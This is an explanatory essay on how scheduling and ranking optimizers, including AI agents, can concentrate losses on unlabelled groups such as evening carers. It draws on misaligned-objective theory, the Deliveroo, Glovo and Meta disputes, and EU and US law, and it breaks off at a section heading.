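# Finding groups harmed by an optimizer when the groups have no label

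## How optimizers concentrate costs on people who share a circumstance

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions to score as high as possible on an objective. Examples include programs that fill next week's shifts at a hospital, rank delivery couriers, book clinic appointments or lay out a school timetable, and an AI agent told to cut a warehouse's overtime bill. The objective is the quantity the system raises or lowers, usually a weighted sum of measures such as wage costs, unfilled shifts and late deliveries.

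Many employers use software of this general kind. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025), a survey of employers, defines algorithmic management as software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers traditionally did. It found that 90% of US firms have at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, though such a tool need not involve AI. The European figure is eight in ten companies, according to *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025). Far fewer European workplaces, one in four, use algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect employees' working lives. The lower figure is more relevant here, because a tool that only logs hours does not allocate anything.

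A change to an optimizer's objective can help most people slightly and hurt a few badly. Those few may share only a situational constraint, meaning a circumstance that limits what a person can do, such as a child to collect at five, a parent who cannot be left alone at night, a period of leave, or a ninety-minute bus ride. A large loss per person that falls on few people is a concentrated cost, and averages often hide it because everyone else gains slightly. People who share a situational constraint, but no attribute that the system records or an audit normally checks, form an unlabelled group. An audit that compares men with women, or older workers with younger ones, can find no disparity even when such a group loses a fifth of its income.

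These circumstances are common. *The Schedules That Work Act* (2025), a fact sheet from the National Women's Law Center, a US advocacy group, reports that about one in four people gives unpaid care to a relative or friend, and that more than two-thirds of those carers are in the workforce. Six in ten adults have a chronic condition that needs regular care. But a single workplace may have only a few people with the same constraint at the same hour.

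### Objectives, weights and constraints

The arithmetic inside these systems is simpler than the software around it. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write a common form of it like this:

minimize f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(x), subject to hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j

The symbol x stands for the whole decision, for instance a complete roster. The base objective f₀ is something like total working time. Each hⱼ is a hard constraint that every acceptable roster must meet. Each vᵢ measures how far the roster violates some preference, and equals zero if the roster satisfies it. The weight wᵢ is the penalty for one unit of violation. Goel and colleagues also describe a lexicographic form, which ranks preferences in tiers so that no gain in a lower tier can make up for a loss in a higher one. With weights, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the violation of any preference.

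Nurse rostering is a good example. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, describes personnel timetabling as constructing a timetable that satisfies coverage constraints, typically with some regard for personal preferences about hours and days off. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules and weights for a contest between rostering programs. Each nurse missing from the ideal number on a shift adds 30 penalty points, and each assignment to a shift that a nurse asked not to work adds 10. Other things equal, these weights mean that a program improves its score by overriding two requests to fill one gap, and breaks even at three, whether or not anyone intended this.

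A request under these rules lists only a nurse, a day and a shift. A nurse who would rather sleep in and a nurse whose child has nowhere to go submit the same three entries, and ignoring either request adds 10 penalty points. These points are summed across nurses, so ten unwanted shifts for one nurse add 100 points, the same as one unwanted shift for each of ten nurses. The rules also penalize each nurse's excess weekends and excess total shifts, which somewhat discourages uneven workloads, but they have no similar penalty for giving one nurse many unwanted shifts. The contest's scoring program prints penalties by type of constraint, and in one sample printout ignored preferences account for 70 of 1,695 points. The user has to switch on a detailed mode to see which nurses' preferences were ignored.

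Writing such an objective used to take a specialist. ASTOR uses a language model to translate a plain-language description into this form, and it reached the correct optimum on 88.5% of 355 test problems that contained preferences. That score measures how well the translation matches the description. If a manager never mentions that some staff cannot work evenings, even an accurate translation will have no term for it.

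### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimizer whose objective covers only part of what matters to a person. The world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises strictly with each of them. Raising any attribute also tightens a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. Each attribute k cannot fall below a minimum, b_k. The optimizer's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

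Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource. The optimizer could then use that resource to increase an attribute the objective includes, which would raise the objective, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation feed that has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero (a simplification of the original), utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four equal 5. An objective that contains only revenue and engagement is highest when each of those is about 7.07 and the other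 two are zero. Moving from the balanced state to that one raises the objective from 10 to about 14.1 and cuts utility from 20 to about 14.1.

A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. Optimization eventually pushes the person below any given level of utility, however low, provided the minimum value of some attribute the objective omits is low enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. It is enough that utility and resource use each split into separate terms for each attribute, that the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and that every attribute always uses up some minimum of resource.

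The theorems make the strong assumptions that the optimizer runs until it can improve no further, that nobody changes the objective on the way, and that everything competes for one resource. Contracts, minimum staffing and managers' vetoes keep most schedulers far from that limit. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists applicability to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. I would not read the theorems as a forecast for any particular roster. But the step in the first proof needs much weaker assumptions, because the objective favours lowering an omitted attribute wherever doing so frees something for a mentioned one. The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose work by relaxing the assumptions, either by holding the omitted attributes fixed or by letting people revise the objective at intervals.

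An objective can also go wrong by rewarding an intermediate step, even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which the objective is correct except that it rewards one intermediate step, with a reward one-twentieth as large as the one for reaching the final goal. Under the example's settings, the highest-scoring policy stays at the intermediate step. Workplace objectives often reward intermediate steps. For example, a delivery platform that wants quick deliveries may reward couriers for being available when orders come in.

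Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern one person's values, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The obvious way to extend the theorems to groups is to treat each person's welfare as one of the attributes. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) provides a way to measure the resulting harm. It defines a system's benefit as the sum of its benefits to individuals, and imagines a provider who sincerely wants to be fair but has to estimate each one. If the estimates are wrong for some people, the provider picks settings θ* instead of the settings θ° it would have chosen with full knowledge. The difference in true benefit, ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°), is an externality, a loss the provider doesn't count. For a class of strictly concave utility functions and small errors, this loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The provider's outputs can pass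 a fairness test and still do harm, because the test relies on the same incomplete picture of what people need.

When an operator changes what earns a reward, who is harmed depends on who can adapt. People who can adapt recover much of what they would have lost, or even come out ahead, while people who cannot bear the full loss. In a ranking they lose a second time, because colleagues who adapt move above them. Economists see a similar pattern in taxes, whose burden falls most heavily on whoever can least change what they buy or sell.

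Money does not always remove the constraint. In Britain, parents who receive the state benefit Universal Credit can reclaim up to 85% of their childcare costs, within a cap, but only for formal providers such as nurseries and childminders. According to the government report *Parents Working Atypical Hours*, those providers typically do not offer evening or weekend care. Policies for Action's *Why Making Parents’ Work Schedules More Predictable Could Benefit Kids* compares working parents with and without just-in-time schedules. It finds that on-call work and last-minute shift changes are associated with more numerous and more informal care arrangements, and with children being left without a mature carer. Other differences between the families may explain part of this correlation. The scheduling software has no record of these children. A courier's four-year-old, for example, is a non-user,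 and Kulynych and colleagues treat harm to non-users as a separate gap in the provider's knowledge.

### A thousand couriers

In a hypothetical example, a delivery platform has 1,000 couriers who each earn €400 a week. The platform introduces a ranking that rewards evening availability. Afterwards, 920 couriers earn €12 more a week. The other 80 care for dependents in the evening, and each loses €90 a week.

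| Couriers | Number | No evening bookings before the change | Weekly change per person | Weekly change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for dependents in the evening | 80 | 72 | −€90 | −€7,200 |
| Everyone else | 920 | 128 | +€12 | +€11,040 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | +€3.84 on average | +€3,840 |

Average pay rises to €403.84, so a dashboard of mean earnings shows an improvement of just under 1%, even though a carer's pay falls by 22.5% to €310. Inequality measures would show this difference if someone computed them.

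The booking records from before the change help identify the carers. Two hundred couriers had no evening bookings, of whom 72 were carers and 128 merely preferred to work in the daytime. "No evening bookings" is a proxy, a recorded feature that partly stands in for an unrecorded one. It catches 72 of the 80 carers, but most of the couriers it catches are not carers, because the bookings don't show whether a courier cannot work at eight in the evening or would rather not.

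The new ranking does separate the carers from the 128, who switched once evenings paid better and joined the winners. The carers could not switch, and their constraint shows up as a failure to respond even though staying where they were lost them €90 a week. Real records would be messier. Some people stay put because they have not noticed the change, or because they value their evenings more than the reward, and in the data they look just like carers.

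### Why the group has no label

No column in the platform's data marks the 80 carers. A booking system records who took each slot, but not why someone left a slot empty. The group also partly changes by the time an auditor has a year of data, because leave ends, a child grows old enough to stay home alone, or a father recovers from an operation. The carers may not know they are a group either, since couriers work alone and each sees only one pay statement.

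The law often has no name for the groups an optimizer harms. A protected ground is an attribute, such as sex, disability or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination, and in many jurisdictions caring for somebody in the evening is not one. Carers there usually have to argue indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected ground at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. (The closest US term is disparate impact.) They must show, for example, that a reward for evening work disadvantages women in particular. Disputes over Deliveroo, Glovo and Meta that reached courts or regulators show how much can depend on linking a disadvantage to a protected ground.

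*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines people for whom no connection exists. It focuses on "algorithmic groups", the categories that AI systems create or use when they make decisions about people. Some of these groups are easy to understand but unprotected, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents. Others are based on patterns that have no name, such as patterns in mouse movements or in the pixels of a photograph. Many of the groups last only a short time, and their members often do not know that they belong.

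On Wachter's reading, European law gives these groups almost no way to gain protection. The EU's Court of Justice declined to add obesity or chronic sickness to the list of protected grounds. In *Parris*, a case about a survivor's pension, it refused to combine age and sexual orientation into a new ground when neither alone established discrimination. Theories of why discrimination is wrong do not help much, because most of them are based on contempt, stigma or a history of oppression. An operator who deploys a ranking may feel no contempt for anybody, and harm to an algorithmic group is more likely to be, in Wachter's words, "the negative side effect of the optimization process".

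She still argues for protection because people lose access to work, credit or education through something they cannot control, which is the harm discrimination law exists to prevent. She calls this lack of control artificial immutability and traces it to five sources: opacity, vagueness, instability, the use of involuntary or invisible data, and the lack of any social concept for the group. Disclosure is therefore at best a partial remedy. Knowing that software tracks eye movements does not give a job applicant control over them, and a complete and honest explanation of the ranking does not change the fact that a courier has a child at home at eight o'clock.

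Wachter's argument does not fit the couriers exactly, because she writes about groups that a system sorts people into. The platform in the example scores evening availability and never sorts anyone by caring duties, so the carers appear as a group only in the results. This makes them harder to find than Wachter's groups, since even a full list of the system's inputs and categories would not include them. They may be better off legally, however. Wachter assumes that algorithmic groups do not correlate with protected ones, and she accepts that existing law can deal with a group once someone shows such a correlation. Her example of indirect discrimination is poor conditions for part-time workers, which usually affect women more than men. Evening care may well follow the same pattern, but someone has to find the carers as a group before anyone can test for it.

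### Three ways to look for such a group

Counterfactual objective analysis re-runs the optimizer on the same cases with a changed objective and compares each person's new result with the original. This is a descriptive name for a family of practices, and practitioners may use another. Subgroup discovery automatically searches a population for describable subsets whose outcomes differ markedly from the rest. Complaint-driven detection collects individual reports of harm and tests whether some group is over-represented among them.

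The re-run would compare each courier's pay with and without the evening reward. The search would then look for combinations of recorded features, such as district, vehicle and booking hours, whose members lost money. Couriers might complain in a dozen separate messages about a bad month, only some of which mention children. Trying many candidate groups also risks a false discovery, a group that appears harmed only because the search was so wide. Among a thousand couriers, some arbitrary group, such as left-handed cyclists from the north of the city, will eventually have a terrible week by chance.

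## Cases that surfaced in court and the legal duties to look earlier

In Italy, trade unions sued the food-delivery platforms Deliveroo and Glovo over how they ranked couriers. In the United States, 26 Meta employees sued over how the company chose people for layoffs. The basic complaint in all three cases was that the company scored people on what they did while working, without considering why some of them were away.

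### Deliveroo's penalty for late cancellations

Deliveroo's Italian riders booked work sessions in advance, and riders with higher scores could book first. Those with the lowest scores had little chance of booking any sessions. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), a short summary of the case, explains that the score combined reliability and participation.

The dispute was about how Deliveroo scored late cancellations. Riders who cancelled a booked session late lost points, according to *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo* (De Petris, 2024), a legal commentary that compares the Deliveroo and Glovo rulings. Deliveroo had programmed exceptions for app failures and road accidents. In those two cases, the software recorded the session as worked and the score did not fall. It made no exception for legally protected absences, such as strikes.

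Local branches of three unions in CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, brought the case in December 2019. They argued that the score penalized lawful absences, such as those for strikes, disability or a young child's illness. On 31 December 2020 the Court of Bologna found the booking conditions discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000. De Petris describes the order as the first in Europe to penalize algorithmic discrimination. Deliveroo disagreed with the order, saying that it had already stopped using the system and that the proceedings had not turned up one actual case of discrimination.

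The court found indirect discrimination against strikers, a narrower legal basis than the complaint's. It reached this finding because Italian law treats union activity as an expression of personal convictions, which are a protected ground. A rider who cancelled because her son had a fever also lost points under the rule, but the court did not base its finding on her situation. De Petris argues that the court's reasoning extends to any protected circumstance that makes constant attendance difficult.

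Deliveroo could have seen signs of the problem without knowing why anyone cancelled. Its booking log recorded the time of each cancellation, and its score history recorded what happened to the rider afterwards. The company could have used these records to count the riders who lost their booking priority after one or two late cancellations and never regained it, then asked some of them why they had cancelled. De Petris also reports the legal scholar Barbera's view that the judge could have found direct discrimination, because the people behind the system could reasonably foresee its effects. The two exceptions support this view, because they show that somebody at Deliveroo had already accepted that riders can miss a session through no fault of their own.

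### Glovo's excellence score

Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy, also let higher-ranked couriers book their slots earlier. The judgment in Tribunale di Palermo (2023) lists four components of Foodinho's "excellence score": customers' ratings, the number of deliveries over the previous 28 days ("contribution"), work around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays ("high-demand hours"), and a penalty for failing to appear in a booked slot. The company said the penalty made up only 5% of the score.

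The unions first had to find out how the system worked. In December 2022 three CGIL unions asked Foodinho for information, and the company supplied part of it only after they had gone to court. The unions then sued for discrimination. No courier had come forward to report a personal loss, and Foodinho pointed out that only eight of its Palermo couriers belonged to any of the three unions.

The unions had described no incident and named no victim, so Foodinho's main procedural objection was that the harm was hypothetical. It argued that a court needs concrete facts, or at least statistics. Judge Fabio Montalto disagreed. Italian law lets representative unions sue over collective discrimination when nobody can directly identify the people it harms. He held that in such a case it is enough for the employer's conduct to have a real and concrete potential to discriminate.

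Foodinho also denied that the score disadvantaged anyone. The company said that the score affected only the order in which couriers booked slots, not how many orders they received, and that few slots ever filled up. Montalto answered that choosing one's hours first is an advantage regardless of its effect on pay, and that "few" full slots still means some. He also cited Foodinho's own argument for the no-show penalty. The company had said that the penalty protected other couriers who wanted the slot, which makes sense only if one courier's booking can keep another out.

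So the evidence was an undisputed description of the scoring rule, plus the company's own statements. The judgment contains no earnings table and no comparison between carers and other couriers. The case could be brought without such data, but nobody learned how many couriers lost slots they wanted or what that cost them. The evidence supports the conclusion that a rule of this kind puts carers at a disadvantage, but does not show how large the disadvantage is.

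The step from family circumstances to a protected ground is the weakest part of the judgment. The unions had alleged discrimination by gender, care needs, disability and age together. Both sides agreed that Foodinho did not know its couriers' personal circumstances. Montalto wrote that a company may not ignore those circumstances when it makes workers compete openly with each other, because doing so indirectly discriminates against workers whose personal or family situation, age or disability puts them behind competitors who are younger, have nobody to care for or have no disability. But he cited only disability and age when he discussed the law's guarantee of equal treatment. The decree he applied, number 216 of 2003, does not list family care, and he did not make the usual argument that carers are mostly women.

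De Petris supplies a firmer basis in a different Italian provision, article 25 of decree 198 of 2006, which expressly protects personal and family care needs. An Italian carer can therefore rely on a named ground. A court in a country without such a provision could accept everything Montalto wrote about disadvantage and still dismiss a carer's claim.

Foodinho might have done better with a stronger justification, because its scoring rule would have been lawful if it served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The company could have tried to show, for example, that it could not staff Saturday evenings without some reward. Instead it appealed to the freedom of enterprise in general terms and said the score served the couriers' own interests. Montalto noted twice that the company had put forward no organizational need for him to weigh.

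The judgment also shows how checking a rule against the facts can show that a group was not harmed. The unions said that the high-demand hours harmed couriers whose religion barred them from working on certain days: Muslims and Adventists on Fridays, Jews on Saturdays and Christians on Sundays. Montalto accepted the claim for Jewish couriers. He rejected it for the Friday group because the weekend high-demand hours fell only on Saturday and Sunday, and for Christians because he thought their faith allowed Sunday work. He also dismissed a complaint about facial recognition, for which the app allowed eight failed attempts in Palermo but 17 in Turin and 18 in L'Aquila. Couriers in different cities do not compete for the same slots, so the lower limit did not disadvantage Palermo couriers against their rivals. He added that the company had based each city's limit on how often it had found people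 there illegally passing on their accounts.

The court declared the contribution, high-demand and no-show criteria discriminatory. It ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination and, after consulting the unions, to adopt a plan to remove its effects. The company also had to pay €40,000, publish the judgment in a national newspaper and display it on its recruitment page for at least 30 days. Montalto refused the unions' request for an impact assessment of the company's automated systems because he found no legal basis for ordering one. He also refused a daily fine for delay, since compliance would require substantial reorganization.

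Foodinho could have used its records to answer the question that the judgment left open. The company said that few slots fill up, so it presumably has a booking log from which to count the full ones. The log would also show which couriers tried to book a full slot, whether most of them never worked weekend evenings, and whether some couriers with excellent customer ratings and steady weekday hours still had to book last.

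### Meta's layoffs

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and told the people affected on 20 May. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in a federal court in California, alleging that Meta had scored and ranked employees with a collection of AI systems. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the alleged inputs included keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, messages, and dashboards of each person's AI-token consumption, a measure of AI tool use.

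The central allegation is that an employee on protected leave, or one whose disability reduces their output, cannot accumulate many of these scores. According to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026), all 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave and had requested or received a disability accommodation. Half had taken leave for family reasons: eight women for pregnancy or maternity leave, four men for parental leave, and one woman to care for a relative. One man also alleged that a manager had warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for layoff, which would be a deliberate penalty for leave rather than the effect of a score that doesn't account for it.

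The allegation is stronger for some inputs than for others. Social Media Today quotes the complaint's list, which includes performance ratings, "calibration scores", output metrics and token consumption. A token count stops growing when someone is away, but a performance rating need not fall, because a manager can base a half-year rating on only the time the person worked. No court has yet examined whether Meta's managers did so.

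Meta denies the claims. Linh Doan, a human-resources director, declared that business leaders had made every selection using neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan also declared that no AI system made a selection and that nobody chose any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. If accurate, the declaration rebuts the claim that AI picked people for dismissal, but it does not fully rebut the claim of disparate impact, which can arise with or without AI. If past ratings had dropped during leave, a human who relied on them would still put people who had taken leave at a disadvantage.

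On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits", but did not find that the plaintiffs were likely to win, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened" and could not show how Meta had used AI. Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, reports that Orrick felt bound to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. Orrick did not endorse that account, and wrote that discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, would have to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses, as Black (2026) reports in *'Wave of the Future'*.

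He also found that arbitration could later compensate for most of the harm, such as lost insurance and unvested shares, but not for harm to immigration status. Four plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes his view that these conditions "likely constitute irreparable harm". He ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

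In August Meta opposed a longer-lasting injunction, calling it a dangerous precedent for business (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). It argued that the plaintiffs could seek the same relief in arbitration, the private process they had agreed to when they joined. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 24 August, Orrick indicated the plaintiffs would probably not get the injunction. He said they could use arbitration to pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs. As far as public reports show, he has not yet issued a final order.

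A count of 26 plaintiffs cannot establish that leave-takers did worse than others. If one Meta employee in ten had taken protected leave in the previous two years, a selection of 8,000 people unrelated to leave would still have included about 800 leave-takers, more than enough for 26 plaintiffs. Showing a disparity requires comparing the share of leave-takers whom Meta selected with the share it selected among similar employees who had not taken leave.

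Meta could calculate both shares in an afternoon. Large employers record leave dates in their personnel systems, so this group has a label, even though an audit by sex, race or age would not use it. US law requires a similar table for age but not for leave. An employer that asks a group of laid-off workers to sign away age-discrimination claims must give those aged 40 or over a list of the job titles and ages of everyone it selected, and the ages of people in the same jobs whom it kept. Anyone with that list can compare layoff rates by age.

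### Scores that grow only while someone is present

Many of the disputed measures are totals over a period. A person's total is their pace multiplied by the time they were present, so absence lowers a score built from totals just as slow work does. Suppose two couriers each make eight deliveries a day under Glovo's 28-day count. One works 20 days and scores 160. The other works ten because her son is in hospital, and scores 80.

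The gap can outlast the absence if the score also controls access to work. When the second courier returns, she has to book after everyone with a higher score. If the remaining slots let her work only 15 days instead of 20, her next full count is 120. By then the hospital stay has dropped out of the 28-day window, but she is still a quarter behind. De Petris describes riders on such platforms losing access to bookings, and so the chance to rebuild their score, until the system gradually excludes them.

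Glovo's high-demand hours criterion works differently because it is based on presence at particular times. A courier who works every weekday lunchtime may have no absences and still score nothing for Saturday evening. A repair that divides deliveries by days worked would therefore help the mother at the hospital but not a father who is alone with his children every weekend.

Both kinds of measure have a reasonable purpose. Platforms need couriers at dinner time, and a courier who books a slot and doesn't show up leaves a customer waiting. The unions challenged a rule that treated attendance the same way for everyone, so they did not have to show that attendance is worthless as a measure.

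### Duties to look in the European Union

In 2023, the Palermo court found no legal basis for ordering an impact assessment. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires this kind of assessment at least every two years. Platforms must evaluate how individual decisions that their automated systems make or support affect the people who work through them, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part and receive the results, which couriers and the authorities can also request.

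The directive's duty to evaluate is wider than its duty to act. The evaluation of "working conditions" is not limited to protected grounds, so it could properly report a loss that falls only on evening carers. But the directive requires the platform to change or abandon the system only where the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights. A group with no legal claim may therefore appear in the report and see nothing change, though its representatives would at least have the figures. Circumstances such as parental leave may also begin and end in the two years between evaluations.

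Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Even after that date, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until national law contains the duty, because a directive binds states. If a state is late, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may have to compensate people who suffer a loss as a result. A platform in a country that met the deadline could arguably wait until December 2028 to complete its first evaluation.

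The directive also limits how a platform may look for harmed groups. Its automated systems may not process personal data to infer a courier's health, disability, religion or union membership, among other things. The list does not include caring for a child, so a platform has more freedom to estimate which couriers care for dependents in the evening than to guess who is ill, although general data-protection law still applies.

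The directive covers only digital labour platforms, so a hospital's roster or a warehouse's shift planner falls outside it. The EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it classifies as high-risk the AI systems that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Some organizations must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups face, and what will happen if the harm occurs. This requirement does not limit the groups to those defined by a protected ground.

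Most private employers, however, do not have to do this assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranks nurses with a high-risk system would be covered, but a courier platform or a company like Meta generally would not. A simple scheduler that fills gaps from a list of available staff may not count as high-risk. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the duties for employment systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

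Until then, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, is the more practical tool for private employers. It requires a data-protection impact assessment when automated evaluation of people leads to decisions that significantly affect them. The assessment must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, not only to their privacy, but it does not have to include a search for groups that fare worse.

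### California's rules and the federal retreat

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them. A scoring system would therefore not be exempt just because people made the final decisions. Employers must keep the related data for four years, which gives a later claimant something to examine.

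One provision covers online application software that screens out, ranks or prioritizes applicants according to when they can work. If this has an adverse impact on people because of their religion, disability or medical condition, it is unlawful unless the requirement is job-related and necessary to the business and the software lets applicants request an accommodation. The provision thus covers cases where a question about availability works as a proxy for one of these characteristics. The law firm Carlton Fields warns in *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026) that data points nobody examines can become proxies that disadvantage protected workers. But the schedule provision covers only applicants, not existing staff, and it does not mention carers.

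The regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of such evidence, relevant in a discrimination case, but they do not require employers to test their systems. Relevant evidence includes how recent and thorough the testing was, its results and the employer's response.

The Trump administration, however, has ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, arguing that such cases undermine merit and treat any imbalance in a workforce as proof of discrimination. ABC News reports that the order led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, to drop cases it had been pursuing for some workers. The underlying law has not changed, so workers can still sue on their own. Several states also prohibit disparate impact under their own statutes.

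The agency's withdrawal is a substantial loss for workers who have signed arbitration agreements. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that such agreements do not bind the EEOC. The agency can also demand an employer's records while it investigates, so it can compare thousands of employees, which a single claimant usually cannot do. Wiessner notes that arbitration prevents the Meta plaintiffs from bringing a class action and that its confidentiality can keep damaging evidence from other employees. The long-running suit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, does not face this obstacle because Workday has no arbitration agreements with its customers' job applicants.

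### When a harmed group has no claim

The example of the thousand couriers shows how much a legal claim can depend on who is in the harmed group. Evening carers lost €90 a week each and everyone else gained €12. Suppose that 300 of the couriers are women, and that 50 of the 80 carers are women. The new ranking harms one woman in six but about one man in 23. On average, women lose €5 a week and men gain about €7.63. A lawyer could argue indirect sex discrimination from those figures, and an ordinary audit by sex would have a good chance of finding the problem.

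Now suppose that only 24 of the carers are women. The ranking then harms 8% of women and 8% of men, and both sexes gain €3.84 on average. The same number of people lose the same amount for the same reason, but they can no longer argue sex discrimination. In a country that does not protect carers as such, the carers would need another legal basis for a claim.

Several laws protect particular groups of carers. New York City forbids discrimination because of caregiver status. EU law forbids employers to treat workers less favourably for taking parental or carers' leave. In *Bervidi* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Italian station worker who had asked for fixed hours so that she could look after her severely disabled son. The court held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination protects a parent in her position, and that the employer must make reasonable adjustments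 unless they would be a disproportionate burden. The ruling does not cover a parent who has no evening childcare for a healthy young child.

US law protects some absences directly. Under the Family and Medical Leave Act, an employer may not count qualifying leave against someone in an employment decision, so a claimant does not have to prove that leave-takers are mostly women. This gives the Meta employees a strong claim if they can prove the facts. But the Act generally requires a year's service with an employer of at least 50 people, and it does not cover independent contractors.

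Other situational constraints, such as a ninety-minute bus ride, an evening class or a promise to sit with an ill neighbour, have almost no legal protection. They are not protected grounds in most places, though they may correlate with one, such as ethnicity in a segregated city. Small numbers make such a link hard to prove. If four of a depot's five carers are women, the pattern may be real, but a statistical test can rarely tell it from chance. A company may still want to find these groups, because their losses are real and often take little to prevent, but it would be under no legal pressure to do so.

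### Why a company may prefer not to know

An employer that searches for harmed groups may create evidence against itself. If Meta had compared selection rates for leave-takers and other employees before 20 May and found a gap, a claimant could demand the result in discovery. Orrick accepted Meta's account for the time being because the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict it. An internal spreadsheet showing such a gap might have given them that evidence.

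Knowing about a harm can also make losing a case more expensive. Under the Family and Medical Leave Act, claimants normally have two years to sue, but three if the violation was wilful. A court doubles the damages unless the employer shows that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think its conduct was lawful. A company that ignored its own warning would struggle to show this. Barbera's argument about Deliveroo supports the same conclusion, because effects that a company has measured are easier to call foreseeable.

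Correcting a harmful criterion can also carry legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored highly. The court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. Excluding leave periods from a productivity score should be much safer, since the change applies to everyone who takes leave and doesn't classify anyone by race or sex. A cautious legal department may still advise against looking for harmed groups, for fear that the employer would be seen as changing its criteria after learning who lost out.

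Companies often respond by having lawyers commission the audit, so that attorney-client privilege protects the lawyers' advice and much of the analysis. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a claimant who obtains the raw records can repeat the calculation. Secrecy also means that the people who could change a scheduler's weights may never see the finding, and the affected workers cannot check it. Public bodies sometimes accept more exposure, as the Dutch government did with an audit of its student-grant checks.

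Foodinho did not know its couriers' circumstances, and Montalto treated that deliberate lack of interest as the source of the discrimination. He could do so because the scoring rule was undisputed and Italian law did not require the unions to identify a victim. The Meta plaintiffs, who were seeking emergency relief at an early stage, first had to show that the alleged system had played any part in the layoffs. A company gains more from not looking for harm when workers must prove it from records that only the company holds.

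The newer rules change this calculation. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate their systems and give workers' representatives the results. California doesn't require employers to test, but a court can hold a lack of testing against them. Neither rule fully prevents a half-hearted search. A platform could compare only men with women, find no difference and file its evaluation without anyone calculating the 80 carers' pay cut.

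## Measuring who gains and who loses, person by person

An analyst can look for an unlabelled group by first checking whether a change has badly hurt anyone, then working out who those people are. The courier platform, for example, needs only a list of pay changes to see that 80 people have lost more than a fifth of their pay.

### Choosing an outcome

The metrics operators already track, such as filled slots, completed deliveries or website visits, can improve while the people involved do worse. A courier cares about income, a patient about days spent waiting, and a nurse about sleep. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a formal definition of harm that uses the affected person's preferences, even if the system pursues a different objective.

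Some of these outcomes aren't recorded, but the records contain a close substitute. A roster doesn't record sleep, but it shows that a nurse who finished at 23:00 started again at 7:00. Gross pay can mislead because it leaves out the costs of earning it. A courier who earns an extra €12 a week by taking an evening slot, but pays a babysitter €35 a week to do so, is €23 a week worse off, yet she counts as a winner if only gross pay is measured. The surest way to learn about such costs is to ask a few of the people affected before choosing what to measure.

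### A ledger of individual changes

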